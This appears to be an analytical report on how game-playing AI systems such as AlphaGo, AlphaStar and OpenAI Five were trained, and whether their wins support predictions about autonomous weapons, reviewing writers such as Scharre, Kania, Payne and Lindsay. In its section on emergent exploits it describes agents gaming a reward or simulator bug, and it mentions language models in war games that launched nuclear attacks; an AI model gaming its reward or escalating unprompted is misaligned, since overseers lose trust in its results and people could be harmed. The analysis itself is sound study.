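# What game-playing AI can and cannot tell us about opposing autonomous weapons

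## How AI systems learned to win at Go, StarCraft and Dota

Between 2016 and 2019, the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI built programs that beat leading human players at the board game Go and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. The programs learned largely by playing against versions of themselves, and some of their tactics surprised the professionals who faced them. Writers on military strategy often cite these victories as evidence of how autonomous weapons will fight. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the programs learned, how much play that took, and the restrictions under which they won.

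### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program repeatedly acts, receives a score called the reward (for example, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and adjusts itself so that actions that scored well become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In the systems described here, the policy comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts in small steps.

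A Go program may start training by placing stones at random. When it loses a game, the result doesn't show which moves were mistakes, so the training procedure makes every move it played slightly less likely. That includes the good moves, but good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, so they become more likely over many games. This can take tens of millions of games.

Training takes more games than any human could play, so many systems learn through self-play, in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This opponent is always available and improves with the learner, so it stays near the learner's level. A frozen policy is one that no longer learns once people put it to use.

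### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Both players see everything and luck plays no part. The game is difficult because there are so many possibilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives about 250 valid moves per turn and 150 moves per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess.

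DeepMind's engineers first trained a network for AlphaGo to predict human experts' next moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning shifted it from predicting experts' moves towards winning games. The retrained network beat the original about 80% of the time. The engineers trained another network to estimate the likely winner from a position, using 30 million positions that each came from a separate self-play game. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. It used a network that picked moves to narrow down which ones to examine, and the network that estimated the winner to evaluate positions, so it did not have to play every line to the end.

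AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0 on a full-sized board, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, and in 2017 it beat the champion Ke Jie. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

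AlphaZero dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random play and supplied essentially nothing but the rules. For each position the network outputs a probability for every move, written **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search of 800 simulated continuations then produces better move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

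(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts. The term with **π** and **p** penalises any gap between the network's first guess and the search result, so the network gradually learns to match its own search results. The last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next batch of games.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, about 1,350 a second, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It played 24 million training games of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go. Its final matches were against other programs, with one minute per move. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it lost none and drew most. It lost eight of 100 games to the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go system by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero used the rules to determine who had won, and its search also relied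 on perfect knowledge of them to work out which position would follow from each move.

### AlphaStar and its league

StarCraft II is a war-themed video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an economy and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players act continuously instead of taking turns, and they see enemy units only when their own units are close enough. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues count about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

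Trial and error from scratch gets stuck in a game like this. A policy that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft clumsily at first and lose, so training steers it away from aircraft before it learns to use them well. DeepMind therefore started from human play again, training AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. This imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, training also penalized the agents (the individual learning players) for straying too far from the human-like policy.

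Plain self-play could also trap an agent in a cycle, which DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* explains with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock will learn to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the one before it, but the agent makes no overall progress. StarCraft armies counter one another in much the same way.

The remedy was league training, a form of self-play among many different agents, some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar's league had three types of agent.

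- Main agents are the ones meant to play the real matches. They train against themselves and against every past player in the league, including opponents they used to beat and no longer can.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents. Their purpose is to find holes in the main agents' play, so that the main agents learn to close them.
- League exploiters play against all past players, looking for a strategy that nobody in the league can handle.

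By default, a past player's chance of being selected as an opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where *x* is the learner's win rate against that player and *p* is a positive number that sets how strongly the scheme favours hard opponents. With *p* = 2, an opponent the learner beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, so the learner meets the harder one 25 times as often. An opponent it always beats has a weight of zero and is never selected. An exploiter that wins under a fifth of its games gets some practice against older versions of the main agents, because it would learn very little from losing constantly.

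The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players, and most weren't. When Vinyals and colleagues tabulated who beat whom across the league, they found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only around 200 involving main agents alone.

AlphaStar's record comes from two quite different versions. In December 2018 a preliminary version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced these results in January, reports that each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years in 14 days of training. The matches used only one map and one of the game's three races, which was not TLO's usual race. The program also read the attributes of all visible units directly, whereas a human has to move a camera around the map. DeepMind attributed the wins to better strategy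 rather than faster clicking or the wider view, but the evidence was mixed. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional, but its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. A prototype restricted to the camera view, with only seven days of training, lost to MaNa, and later tests found that the camera view did reduce performance.

The second version, from later in 2019, played all three races through a camera view. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and it reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds on top of the gaps between its observations. TLO, a professional player who was by then a member of the team and an author of the paper, vouched for the fairness of these limits. Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players in the league. Playing anonymously on the game's public servers, this version of AlphaStar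 ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, though Vinyals and colleagues note that such games do not directly measure how well opponents could exploit its weaknesses if they played it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero", and each team tries to destroy a central building in the enemy base. A team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions per hero. An early choice may pay off only many minutes later, which makes it hard to work out during training which choices led to the result.

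Berner and colleagues dealt with this partly through scale and partly through the reward. A single win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives little information to learn from, so they rewarded winning, but also intermediate events such as kills and the collection of resources. They subtracted whatever the other team earned, which made the reward zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain was exactly the other's loss. In 80% of training games the latest policy played itself, and in the remaining 20% it played older versions, to keep it able to beat them.

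OpenAI's Dota system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game over ten months (OpenAI, 2019). During that time, engineers transferred its policy from one version of the game to the next. An earlier system, trained on about 10,000 years of play, had lost its matches at Dota's 2018 world championship. On 13 April 2019, the newer system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training computation.

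The match used a restricted form of Dota, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts handled some tasks, including the order in which heroes bought items. The system received all visible information as data at every step, while a human has to click around to find it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 250 for typical human visual reactions. Berner and colleagues do not think the differences in how the system and humans received game information biased the comparison much.

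OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and the system won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had started. Without those games, the win rate is still about 99%. The 42 losses were to 29 teams.

### Three kinds of emergent exploit

Some of what these programs learned was good play that people had overlooked. AlphaStar's agents built more workers at a base than was customary, which strengthened their economies. The term "emergent exploit" is narrower. It means an effective tactic, found in training, that the designers neither programmed nor foresaw and that uses a weakness in the opponent, the rules or the scoring. These three kinds of exploit have little in common except that the designers did not expect them.

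**Exploits of an opponent's weakness** work because of how a particular opponent plays. AlphaStar's league deliberately produced such exploits. A main exploiter could base its whole strategy on one gap in the main agents' defences, though Vinyals and colleagues warn that such specialist strategies are not necessarily robust themselves. Early in the preliminary league, agents favoured quick, risky rushes, but these fell out of use as other agents learned to defend against them.

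**Exploits of the rules or simulator** rely on something that the game's rules or software allow but nobody intended. For example, if a flight simulator checks for collisions sixty times a second, a fast enough drone could pass through a thin wall between two checks. Trial and error might well find this trick, because nothing in training distinguishes a bug from a law of physics. The trick would work against any opponent in that simulator, but not outside it.

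**Exploits of the scoring** work because the reward differs from what the designers wanted. OpenAI Five, for example, was rewarded for collecting resources, so it could in principle have learned to pile up gold while neglecting to win. In practice, the designers found that their initial choice of rewards worked fairly well, though they suspect it influenced the system's style of play.

Researchers can test whether a tactic exploits the opponent, the simulator or the scoring by changing one of them and checking whether the tactic still works. If it fails against a different opponent of similar strength, it was probably exploiting a weakness in the old one. If it stops working once programmers repair the simulator, it depended on a flaw there. A tactic that keeps earning reward without winning any more games is exploiting the scoring. One tactic can do more than one of these at once.

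### When two autonomous weapons meet

A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets itself, whether or not its policy was learned. A ship's gun qualifies if it picks out and fires at incoming missiles once the crew switches it to automatic, even if programmers wrote its entire policy by hand. The analogy with games matters most for weapons with trained policies, because those could contain tactics that nobody designed.

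Two such systems interact when each observes the other's behaviour and reacts to it faster than people can intervene. Suppose one side's patrol drone turns towards a ship. The other side's interceptor classifies the turn as the start of an attack and closes in, and the patrol drone then treats the approaching interceptor as a threat. If each reaction takes half a second, there are twenty reactions in ten seconds, and an operator might easily spend that long working out what is on the screen. People decided to activate both systems, and where, but they did not decide on any of the twenty reactions.

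The famous matches mostly set a machine against people. The closest thing in these projects to one weapon meeting another is the training itself, where machine played machine millions of times with nobody in between, along with AlphaZero's matches against rival programs. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods would carry over to any zero-sum contest between two teams that engineers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That forecast has conditions built into it. Altogether the game results share six:

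- The rules were known in advance and stayed the same throughout a match.
- The game itself defined what counted as winning, and designers could turn that into a reward.
- Developers could replay the game from the start as often as their computers allowed.
- The opponents in the reported matches either did not learn at all or had little time to adapt.
- Both sides in self-play came out of the same training process.
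- Nothing was at stake for the system beyond the score.

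## How strategy writers argue from games to war

David Silver, a DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaStar, saw no immediate, direct military application for it, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). He thought StarCraft's science-fiction setting made it too unlike real fighting, and he said DeepMind had a policy of never helping to develop military applications.

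The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield* cites AlphaStar's success as a reason to keep machines from taking charge of real battlefields. It also describes Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that won the 1981 US championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of 100 ships. The organisers overhauled the rules to thwart computers, but Eurisko won again the next year. Lenat withdrew it when officials threatened to abolish the tournament if a computer won a third time.

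Opponents of military AI rely on the analogy between games and war as much as enthusiasts do, because an AI's skill at StarCraft is a reason to fear an AI general only if that skill carries over to war.

### The advantages Scharre sees

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues in detail that some lessons from game-playing AI apply to war. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), adapted from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, lists seven areas in which game-playing systems outperform people: precision, speed, coordination, situational awareness, resource management, aggressiveness and risk-taking. He thinks all seven would be valuable in war.

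His evidence for speed and coordination comes largely from Dota 2. OpenAI Five spotted and countered attacks faster than human players could, despite a delay meant to match human reactions. Its heroes hit enemy units at the right moment, with no more damage than needed. It also took in the whole map at once, while human players concentrate on the part where the fighting is. Avoiding blunders is another advantage. After playing AlphaStar, the StarCraft professional MaNa said he had realised how much his own game relied on forcing mistakes out of his opponents.

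Scharre concludes that game-playing systems match risk to the situation better than people do, but are neither bolder nor more timid overall. AlphaGo played cautiously once it was ahead, because its designers had trained it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. AlphaZero gave up chess pieces early for a better position much later. OpenAI Five sometimes attacked with badly wounded heroes when human players would have been cautious.

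Scharre also thinks AI systems fight differently from humans. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its most famous move against Lee Sedol. The poker program Libratus made bets as large as twenty times the pot, which expert players don't do. Scharre's opening example is closer to war. In a simulated dogfight, an AI pilot took head-on gunshots that pilot training rules forbid.

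Scharre draws a conclusion about command from StarCraft and Dota. Both sides have the same units and information, he argues, so any advantage must come from how the machine processes that information, decides and acts. The claim about equal information is shaky, because OpenAI Five and the first AlphaStar directly received information that their opponents had to look for, and AlphaStar did worse with a camera view. Some of the advantage that Scharre credits to better command therefore came from a better view of the game. A military system might also have a better view than its opponent, but it would depend on radars and cameras that miss things and misidentify them.

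Scharre says that the specific algorithms and tactics of game-playing systems such as AlphaStar would not translate to real combat, but he expects their general strengths to carry over. He suggests that a military that used trained algorithms in command functions could leave its competitors "demoralized and helpless".

Scharre then gives several reasons for doubt. People found situations that Libratus had not worked out, and its developers had to fill the gaps overnight. In one Dota match, OpenAI let an audience choose the program's heroes. The audience picked a bad team, and the program stuck to familiar tactics that didn't suit those heroes. Whenever the game's publisher changed Dota, OpenAI's engineers had to rework the network by hand, in a process they called surgery. Scharre expects this brittleness to be a serious handicap in war, where an enemy can do things that the designers did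 not anticipate. He recommends more prototypes, experiments and war games.

Several of the strengths have the same source as the brittleness. Heavy practice at one restricted game made OpenAI Five's coordination precise, but it also made the system cope badly with a strange team. It therefore doesn't make sense to assume that the coordination will carry over to war while treating the brittleness as a separate problem for engineers to fix later. Raw reaction speed is different, because a machine can react quickly in a situation it has never practised, though it may react wrongly.

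### AlphaGo and Chinese military thinking

The Chinese People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually learns from other countries' wars, but the defence analyst Elsa Kania reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that it learned about AI from the board game Go. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the PLA held high-level seminars about the match. Its strategists thought the match showed that AI could handle analysis and planning as complex as war requires, and might even surpass the human mind at it. Kania's later, longer study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), quotes a Chinese commentary that likens the Go board to the battlefield and the player to a commander.

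Some PLA writers also expected a battlefield "singularity", a point where combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders would keep ultimate authority but would not take part in individual decisions. Requiring human approval could then become a liability.

Go provides some evidence for AI in command but almost none for the singularity, which is a claim about speed. AlphaGo showed that a machine could make better decisions than an expert in a complicated contest. But Go players take turns, so AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol by moving before he could reply. Evidence about speed has to come from real-time games such as StarCraft, or from weapons.

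Kania does not present any of this as Chinese doctrine, and she found no consensus within the PLA. She saw signs of perhaps irrational enthusiasm, but also writers who warned that AI is not "all powerful". The PLA's habit of centralising command could encourage or discourage its use of AI. Senior officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that lets them bypass those subordinates, or they might be just as unwilling to delegate to the machine.

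The PLA hasn't fought a war since 1979, which gives it a particular reason to take games seriously. In *Learning Without Fighting* (China Brief, 2019), Kania describes war-gaming as one way to make up for the missing experience, with AlphaGo as an inspiration. In September 2017 Prophet 1.0, an AI system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams at a war game by seven to one. It won again that December, three to one, and in April 2018 another system, Xiao Yi, won six to two.

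These are small numbers of games, and people wrote the rules of each war game and decided what counts as winning, so a win only extends the evidence from one game to another. Kania herself asks whether the PLA might overestimate how far such lessons apply, and she expects the move to a real battlefield to be difficult. Another competition in 2018 included matches between rival AI agents, which are closer to two opposing weapons than AlphaGo's matches with people were.

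Hu Xiaofeng, the general who led the PLA's war-gaming work, has since written about AI and war without mentioning Go. He and Rong Ming, who both teach at China's National Defense University, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in the army's official newspaper in January 2025. Rong and Hu (2025) argue from large language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI on a par with human intelligence. They still expect reaction speeds far beyond human capability, and swarms of autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to defend against.

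They are also more doubtful than the commentators of 2016 and 2017. They write that AGI might reduce miscalculation but might also make people overconfident, and that nobody has practical experience of using it in war. They want AGI to remain under human control, and mention war-game research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks".

Hu doesn't use the Go argument, although his work on AI war games makes him one of the likelier people to do so. One article can't show that the argument has disappeared from Chinese military writing. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* says that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical questions, such as how to deploy the Chinese language model DeepSeek, what to buy, and how to connect command and sensor networks. Even the article's broad discussion of AGI had no visible follow-up.

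American officials have also used Go, though mostly to explain China. At a US Army symposium on AI in November 2019, the army's acting under secretary, James McPherson, said the game gives insight into Chinese strategic thinking. An executive from the drone company Shield AI made a similar point. Kelsey Atherton, who reported on the event for C4ISRNET, objected that a program built to play one game reveals nothing about anyone's strategy, and said the same caution applies to StarCraft. AlphaGo's results cannot support this use of Go, which is an argument about national character.

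### Payne's combatants and strategists

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of war at King's College London, separates fighting from strategy in his book *I, Warbot* (2021). Hoffman (2023) explains in a review, *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, that Payne distinguishes exploratory, combinatorial and transformative creativity. Payne credits AlphaGo and Libratus with the first two, which work with patterns and probabilities in existing data. He doesn't find transformative creativity in AI. People need it when a problem is new, or when an old problem needs a solution that nobody has yet conceived.

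AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol astonished observers, but it was still a legal move on a board of fixed size. Lee couldn't respond by enlarging the board or bringing in a third player, whereas an enemy in war can do things of that sort.

Payne concludes that "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." He expects machines to be brilliant at narrow tasks and naive about strategy, partly because they lack empathy, and he favours teams of people and machines. (He has since put language models on both sides of simulated nuclear crises, experiments that Panda and Reddie (2026) discuss in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*.)

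The distinction between tactics and strategy is useful, but new problems arise in tactics too. John Bolen, a US Army major, describes an example from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (2025). Azerbaijan flew remotely piloted biplanes to provoke Armenian air defences into reacting, then destroyed the exposed defences with armed drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and crash into it). The trick works on any defender that reacts predictably to an approaching aircraft, and a trained policy could easily be such a defender. Payne's machines would be incredible combatants only as long as the enemy kept to situations covered by their training.

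### The critics

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023) reject even Payne's limited claim. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that command decisions need abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. Induction means generalising from past cases, and abduction means looking for the best explanation of a particular, often surprising, fact. A commander who finds an important bridge undefended would be wiser to ask why than to count how often undefended bridges have turned out to be safe, since the enemy may have fled, run short of troops or mined it.

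They hold that no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction, and that this limits AI in tactical command as much as in strategy. They quote two naval writers, Adam Aycock and William Glenney, who said that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but find this view not pessimistic enough because Aycock and Glenney seem to grant AI some tactical ability.

AlphaStar's success at StarCraft is a problem for this argument. It saw only part of the map and had to act on what the opponent was probably doing elsewhere, yet it outranked nearly every human player. It learned good responses to hidden causes by trial and error, whether or not that counts as abduction. But those causes all came from within the game, because opponents could build only from StarCraft's fixed list of units and buildings. Hunter and Bowen's argument is much more convincing where the enemy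 can add to the list. Their argument is also about commanders, and a missile interceptor has little need for the kind of reasoning that explains why a bridge is undefended.

Jon Lindsay takes a different approach in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), asking what made AI succeed in business and whether armies have the same things. He builds on *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article he wrote with Avi Goldfarb. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising an image as well as forecasting the weather. By judgment they mean deciding which outcomes are worth having. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much the walker minds getting wet. They argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, good data and good judgment become more valuable, so armies that adopt AI will depend more on people.

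On this view, games suit AI because people have already judged what the aim is, which is to win, and because there are millions of earlier games to learn from. With an autonomous weapon, someone still has to judge before launch what it may attack.

Lindsay then discusses eight conditions that favour machine learning, which he takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The table compares his remarks on war with conditions in the games.

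| Condition that favours machine learning | In the games | In war, according to Lindsay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs lead to clear outputs | A position leads to a move | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of examples exist, or people can create them | Self-play creates millions | Each war is unusual; exercises cover some tactical situations |
| Feedback is clear, with definite goals | A win or a loss | Goals are vague, disputed and liable to change |
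| The task needs no long reasoning from common sense | The rules contain nearly everything relevant | Most command decisions need it |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | A player need not justify a move | Commanders answer for decisions, sometimes in court |
| Errors are tolerable | A lost game costs nothing | Often tolerable, but much less so in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation |
| The thing to learn changes slowly | The rules stay put during a match | Weapons and methods keep changing |
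| The task needs no physical skill | Moves are data | Fighting is physical, and equipment breaks |

Lindsay notes that if AI speeds up war as much as its promoters expect, it will undermine one of the conditions it depends on.

He also revives a warning from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project. Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. He also argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions first. Military software normally becomes reliable because people fix it in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to navy ships to make repairs. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for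 such fixes.

Parnas was writing about hand-programmed software, and a trained system doesn't need somebody to write out every rule. But his point about the day of battle also applies to a frozen policy, which learned from examples of an enemy who may now be behaving differently. Lindsay expects enemies to create this mismatch on purpose. They could corrupt the data that AI systems rely on, or move the fighting to places and kinds of target the systems weren't trained on.

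Still, Lindsay accepts that automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions already work. He explains that every war has some structure. Armies have procedures, geography limits what each side can do, and some problems stay stable long enough for a machine to learn them. Azerbaijan's commanders, for example, marked out blocks of airspace and ground in which weapons could engage targets without further human action, according to Bolen. This gave the weapons a small, simple environment within a complicated war. Lindsay even allows that tactical combat might work as a game, which a side wins by destroying more enemies while preserving more of its own forces, and that AI might excel at it. His doubts grow as the task gets closer to the political purpose of the war.

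He wrote in 2023 that the AI then attracting attention only automated prediction. That description may now seem too narrow given later systems, but his points about data, disputed goals and enemies who change their behaviour don't depend on it.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that proposes courses of action to commanders. He grants that such tools can speed up planning, produce more options and reduce a planning staff's mental load, but he worries that officers will rely too heavily on whatever they can count. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who stressed chance and friction in war, and on the failures of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by numbers. His concern has little to do with how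 two weapons would interact, but it is relevant to any system trained to maximise a score.

### The argument, step by step

These writers seldom set the argument out in full. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Trained systems beat the best human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, partly through speed, precision and tactics that nobody had taught them.
2. These games resemble combat. Opponents compete for territory or resources, and in StarCraft and Dota they do it in real time with much of the enemy hidden.
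3. The things that produced the wins in the games are also present in combat.
4. Therefore trained systems will show the same strengths and habits in combat.

AI's wins at games are well documented, and games do resemble war up to a point. But the argument also depends on a claim about causes, that AI won because of features games share with war. Strategy writers tend to leave this claim unstated, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in the way that matters. A flight simulator, for example, is enough like an aircraft to train pilots, but it can't transport anyone.

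Most of the critics attack the step from games to war, which they can do without denying that AlphaGo was good at Go. Lindsay says that war lacks the data and settled goals that made AI work elsewhere. Hunter and Bowen say that war calls for a kind of reasoning that the games didn't need. Scharre's own warning about brittleness is another objection to this step.

### Three different claims

The conclusion is also vague, because "the same strengths and habits" can mean several things. It helps to separate three claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

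- Machines can outperform people at some combat tasks.
- Machines will fight in ways that people find unfamiliar.
- Opposing machines will behave towards each other as game agents do.

Machines can outperform people at some combat tasks, and we hardly need games to show it. A ship's automatic gun can react to an incoming missile faster than a sailor can, even with a hand-written policy. Scharre and Payne both accept the claim, and Lindsay accepts it for stable, well-defined problems. Hunter and Bowen deny it for command, but there are plenty of other combat tasks. The games provide evidence that trained machines can also be good at coordinating many units, not just at reacting quickly, at least after enough practice.

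The claim that machines will fight in unfamiliar ways needs more support. The evidence comes from several quite different games, including Go, chess, poker and Dota, so the pattern probably isn't peculiar to one of them. But a tactic may surprise people because it is brilliant or because it relies on a bug in the simulator. AlphaGo's figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how rarely a human would play the move, not how good the move was.

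The claim about opposing machines matters most for autonomous weapons, but the famous matches provide the least evidence about it. They pitted a machine against people, so much of what they measured was the difference between the two. OpenAI Five reacted about 33 milliseconds faster than a typical person, but it would have no such advantage against a machine with the same reaction time. Similarly, if MaNa won games by forcing mistakes, a machine that made few mistakes was bound to trouble him, but two such machines would have to beat each other in some other way.

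Human opponents also slow the game down. When a person takes a few seconds to work out what the machine is doing, the machine has to wait for the next move. With two machines, one system's reaction can immediately trigger the other's, as when the patrol drone and the interceptor each mistook the other's response for an attack. No match between a machine and a person could have shown whether such a chain of reactions settles down or escalates.

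We also can't tell from a machine's record against people whether it would beat another machine. AlphaStar's league contained rock-paper-scissors cycles, so an agent's result could depend heavily on which opponent it met. Those agents also came from a single training process, while two hostile armies would build their systems separately and in secret. AlphaZero did play programs from other developers, Stockfish and Elmo, but both sides could see the whole board and knew all the rules.

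Scharre, Payne and AlphaGo's admirers in the PLA do not establish that opposing machines will behave as game agents do, and Scharre doesn't try to. Readers who accept that machines beat people at war games tend to assume it later, when they start to imagine swarms fighting swarms.

### When a difference between games and war matters

War differs from games in many ways, and listing them proves very little. A difference matters when it removes something that caused the game result, and the rest of this report judges differences by that test.

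Silver's remark about science fiction fails the test. If an artist redrew StarCraft's aliens as tanks and infantry without changing the game's numbers, AlphaStar would play exactly as before, so the absence of aliens from real wars doesn't affect whether its results apply there. The Chinese commentary on the Go board makes the same mistake with a similarity, since any likeness between the board and a battlefield played no part in AlphaGo's wins.

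The common objection that war is more complicated than a game is also incomplete. Go has far more possible moves than chess, but self-play worked for both. Complexity matters if it removes something that training relied on, such as the ability to simulate the contest accurately.

This test separates those of Lindsay's eight conditions that helped produce the game results from those that didn't. Plentiful examples, clear feedback and a slowly changing task all helped, so their absence would matter a great deal. Having to explain decisions, to a court martial for instance, may be a very good reason not to field a weapon, but freedom from that requirement isn't why AlphaStar won.

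The answer can also vary from one game result to another. A quick reaction needs fast sensors and computers. An emergent exploit needs a great many attempts, a reward that registers success, and a weakness that remains when the policy is deployed. The speed might therefore carry over to war even if the exploits do not. Finding out requires asking, for each condition, what it contributed to the result, whether it holds for opposing military systems, and what happened when researchers or opponents removed it.

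If the cause of a game result is missing in war, the result is no longer evidence for the prediction, but the prediction could still come true for some other reason. The test is also easy to misapply, because it is easy to misjudge what the cause was. The organisers of the Traveller championship presumably thought their new rules would remove whatever Eurisko's win had depended on, and they were wrong.

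## Games have fixed, known rules

A Go player can only place a stone, pass or resign, and both players know what each of those moves does. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol under the same rules as in its training games, so what it had learned about capturing stones still applied.

AlphaGo's training relied on all of this. A policy gets practice only against moves that occur in training, so if the rules leave a move out, the policy is never rewarded for being able to defend against it. Searching ahead doesn't fill the gap, because the search considers only moves that the rules allow.

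Dota 2 changes more than Go does because its publisher, Valve, releases new versions that alter the items, the map and what the heroes can do. OpenAI's engineers published a detailed account of how they kept up with these changes.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's network took in a fixed list of numbers describing the game and chose from a fixed list of actions. A new item could require extra numbers and an extra action, and the old network had no place for either. Training a network from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the engineers altered the existing network, which they called "surgery", and then trained it further.

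While training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, OpenAI adapted the partly trained network to a change about once every two weeks. Most of the changes were OpenAI's own, such as showing the network a timer that it hadn't seen before. "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" lists 15 dated changes, only three of which were new versions of the game.

The engineers wanted the altered network to play exactly as before until further training changed it. Suppose one unit computes 2a + 3b from inputs a and b, and the engineers want to add a third input, c. They make the unit compute 2a + 3b + 0c. The result is the same as before, whatever c is, so the network loses no skill. If c is useful, training changes the zero to another number.

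For extra units inside the network, the engineers used a variation on this. They gave each new unit random incoming weights (the numbers that multiply its inputs) and set its outgoing weights to zero, so it didn't affect the next layer at first. The incoming weights had to be random because identical units would receive identical adjustments and stay identical. This method didn't work when they doubled the network's memory from 2,048 units to 4,096, because memory units feed back into one another. They gave the new memory units small random weights instead, as large as possible without noticeably hurting play.

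*Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) describes the general problem as working out which parts of a trained network can be kept after a change and which must be retrained from scratch. Engineers had previously relied on rules of thumb.

Adding new actions caused a different problem. In Dota, a player can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called a buyback. A hand-written script originally decided when OpenAI Five would buy back. When the engineers gave this decision to the network all at once, the network made worse choices than the script had. Both sides in the training games now misused buybacks, so the network began adapting its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. After that, the engineers introduced new features in a small share of training games and raised the share gradually, slowing down if the system's skill fell.

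Scharre writes that the model would often struggle with even modest changes unless engineers reworked or retrained it. But Berner and colleagues found that when Dota was updated, the old policy usually played well enough in the new version to adapt smoothly.

But the system adapted by training on the new version. Eight days before the match against OG, OpenAI moved it to the version used in that match. At OpenAI's reported average of 250 years of play per day, eight days of uninterrupted training would come to about 2,000 years. Scharre is right that the policy needed retraining, though he may overstate how badly it played in the meantime.

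OpenAI also had Valve's help. In an online question-and-answer session in April 2019, which a team member opened under the username nadipity, the developers explained that Valve had given them copies of the game that would not change while they retrained the system. They also said they wouldn't keep the system open to the public because it would become a little more outdated with each new version of Dota. When an enemy changes tactics in a war, the other side doesn't get a working copy of the new conditions to train on.

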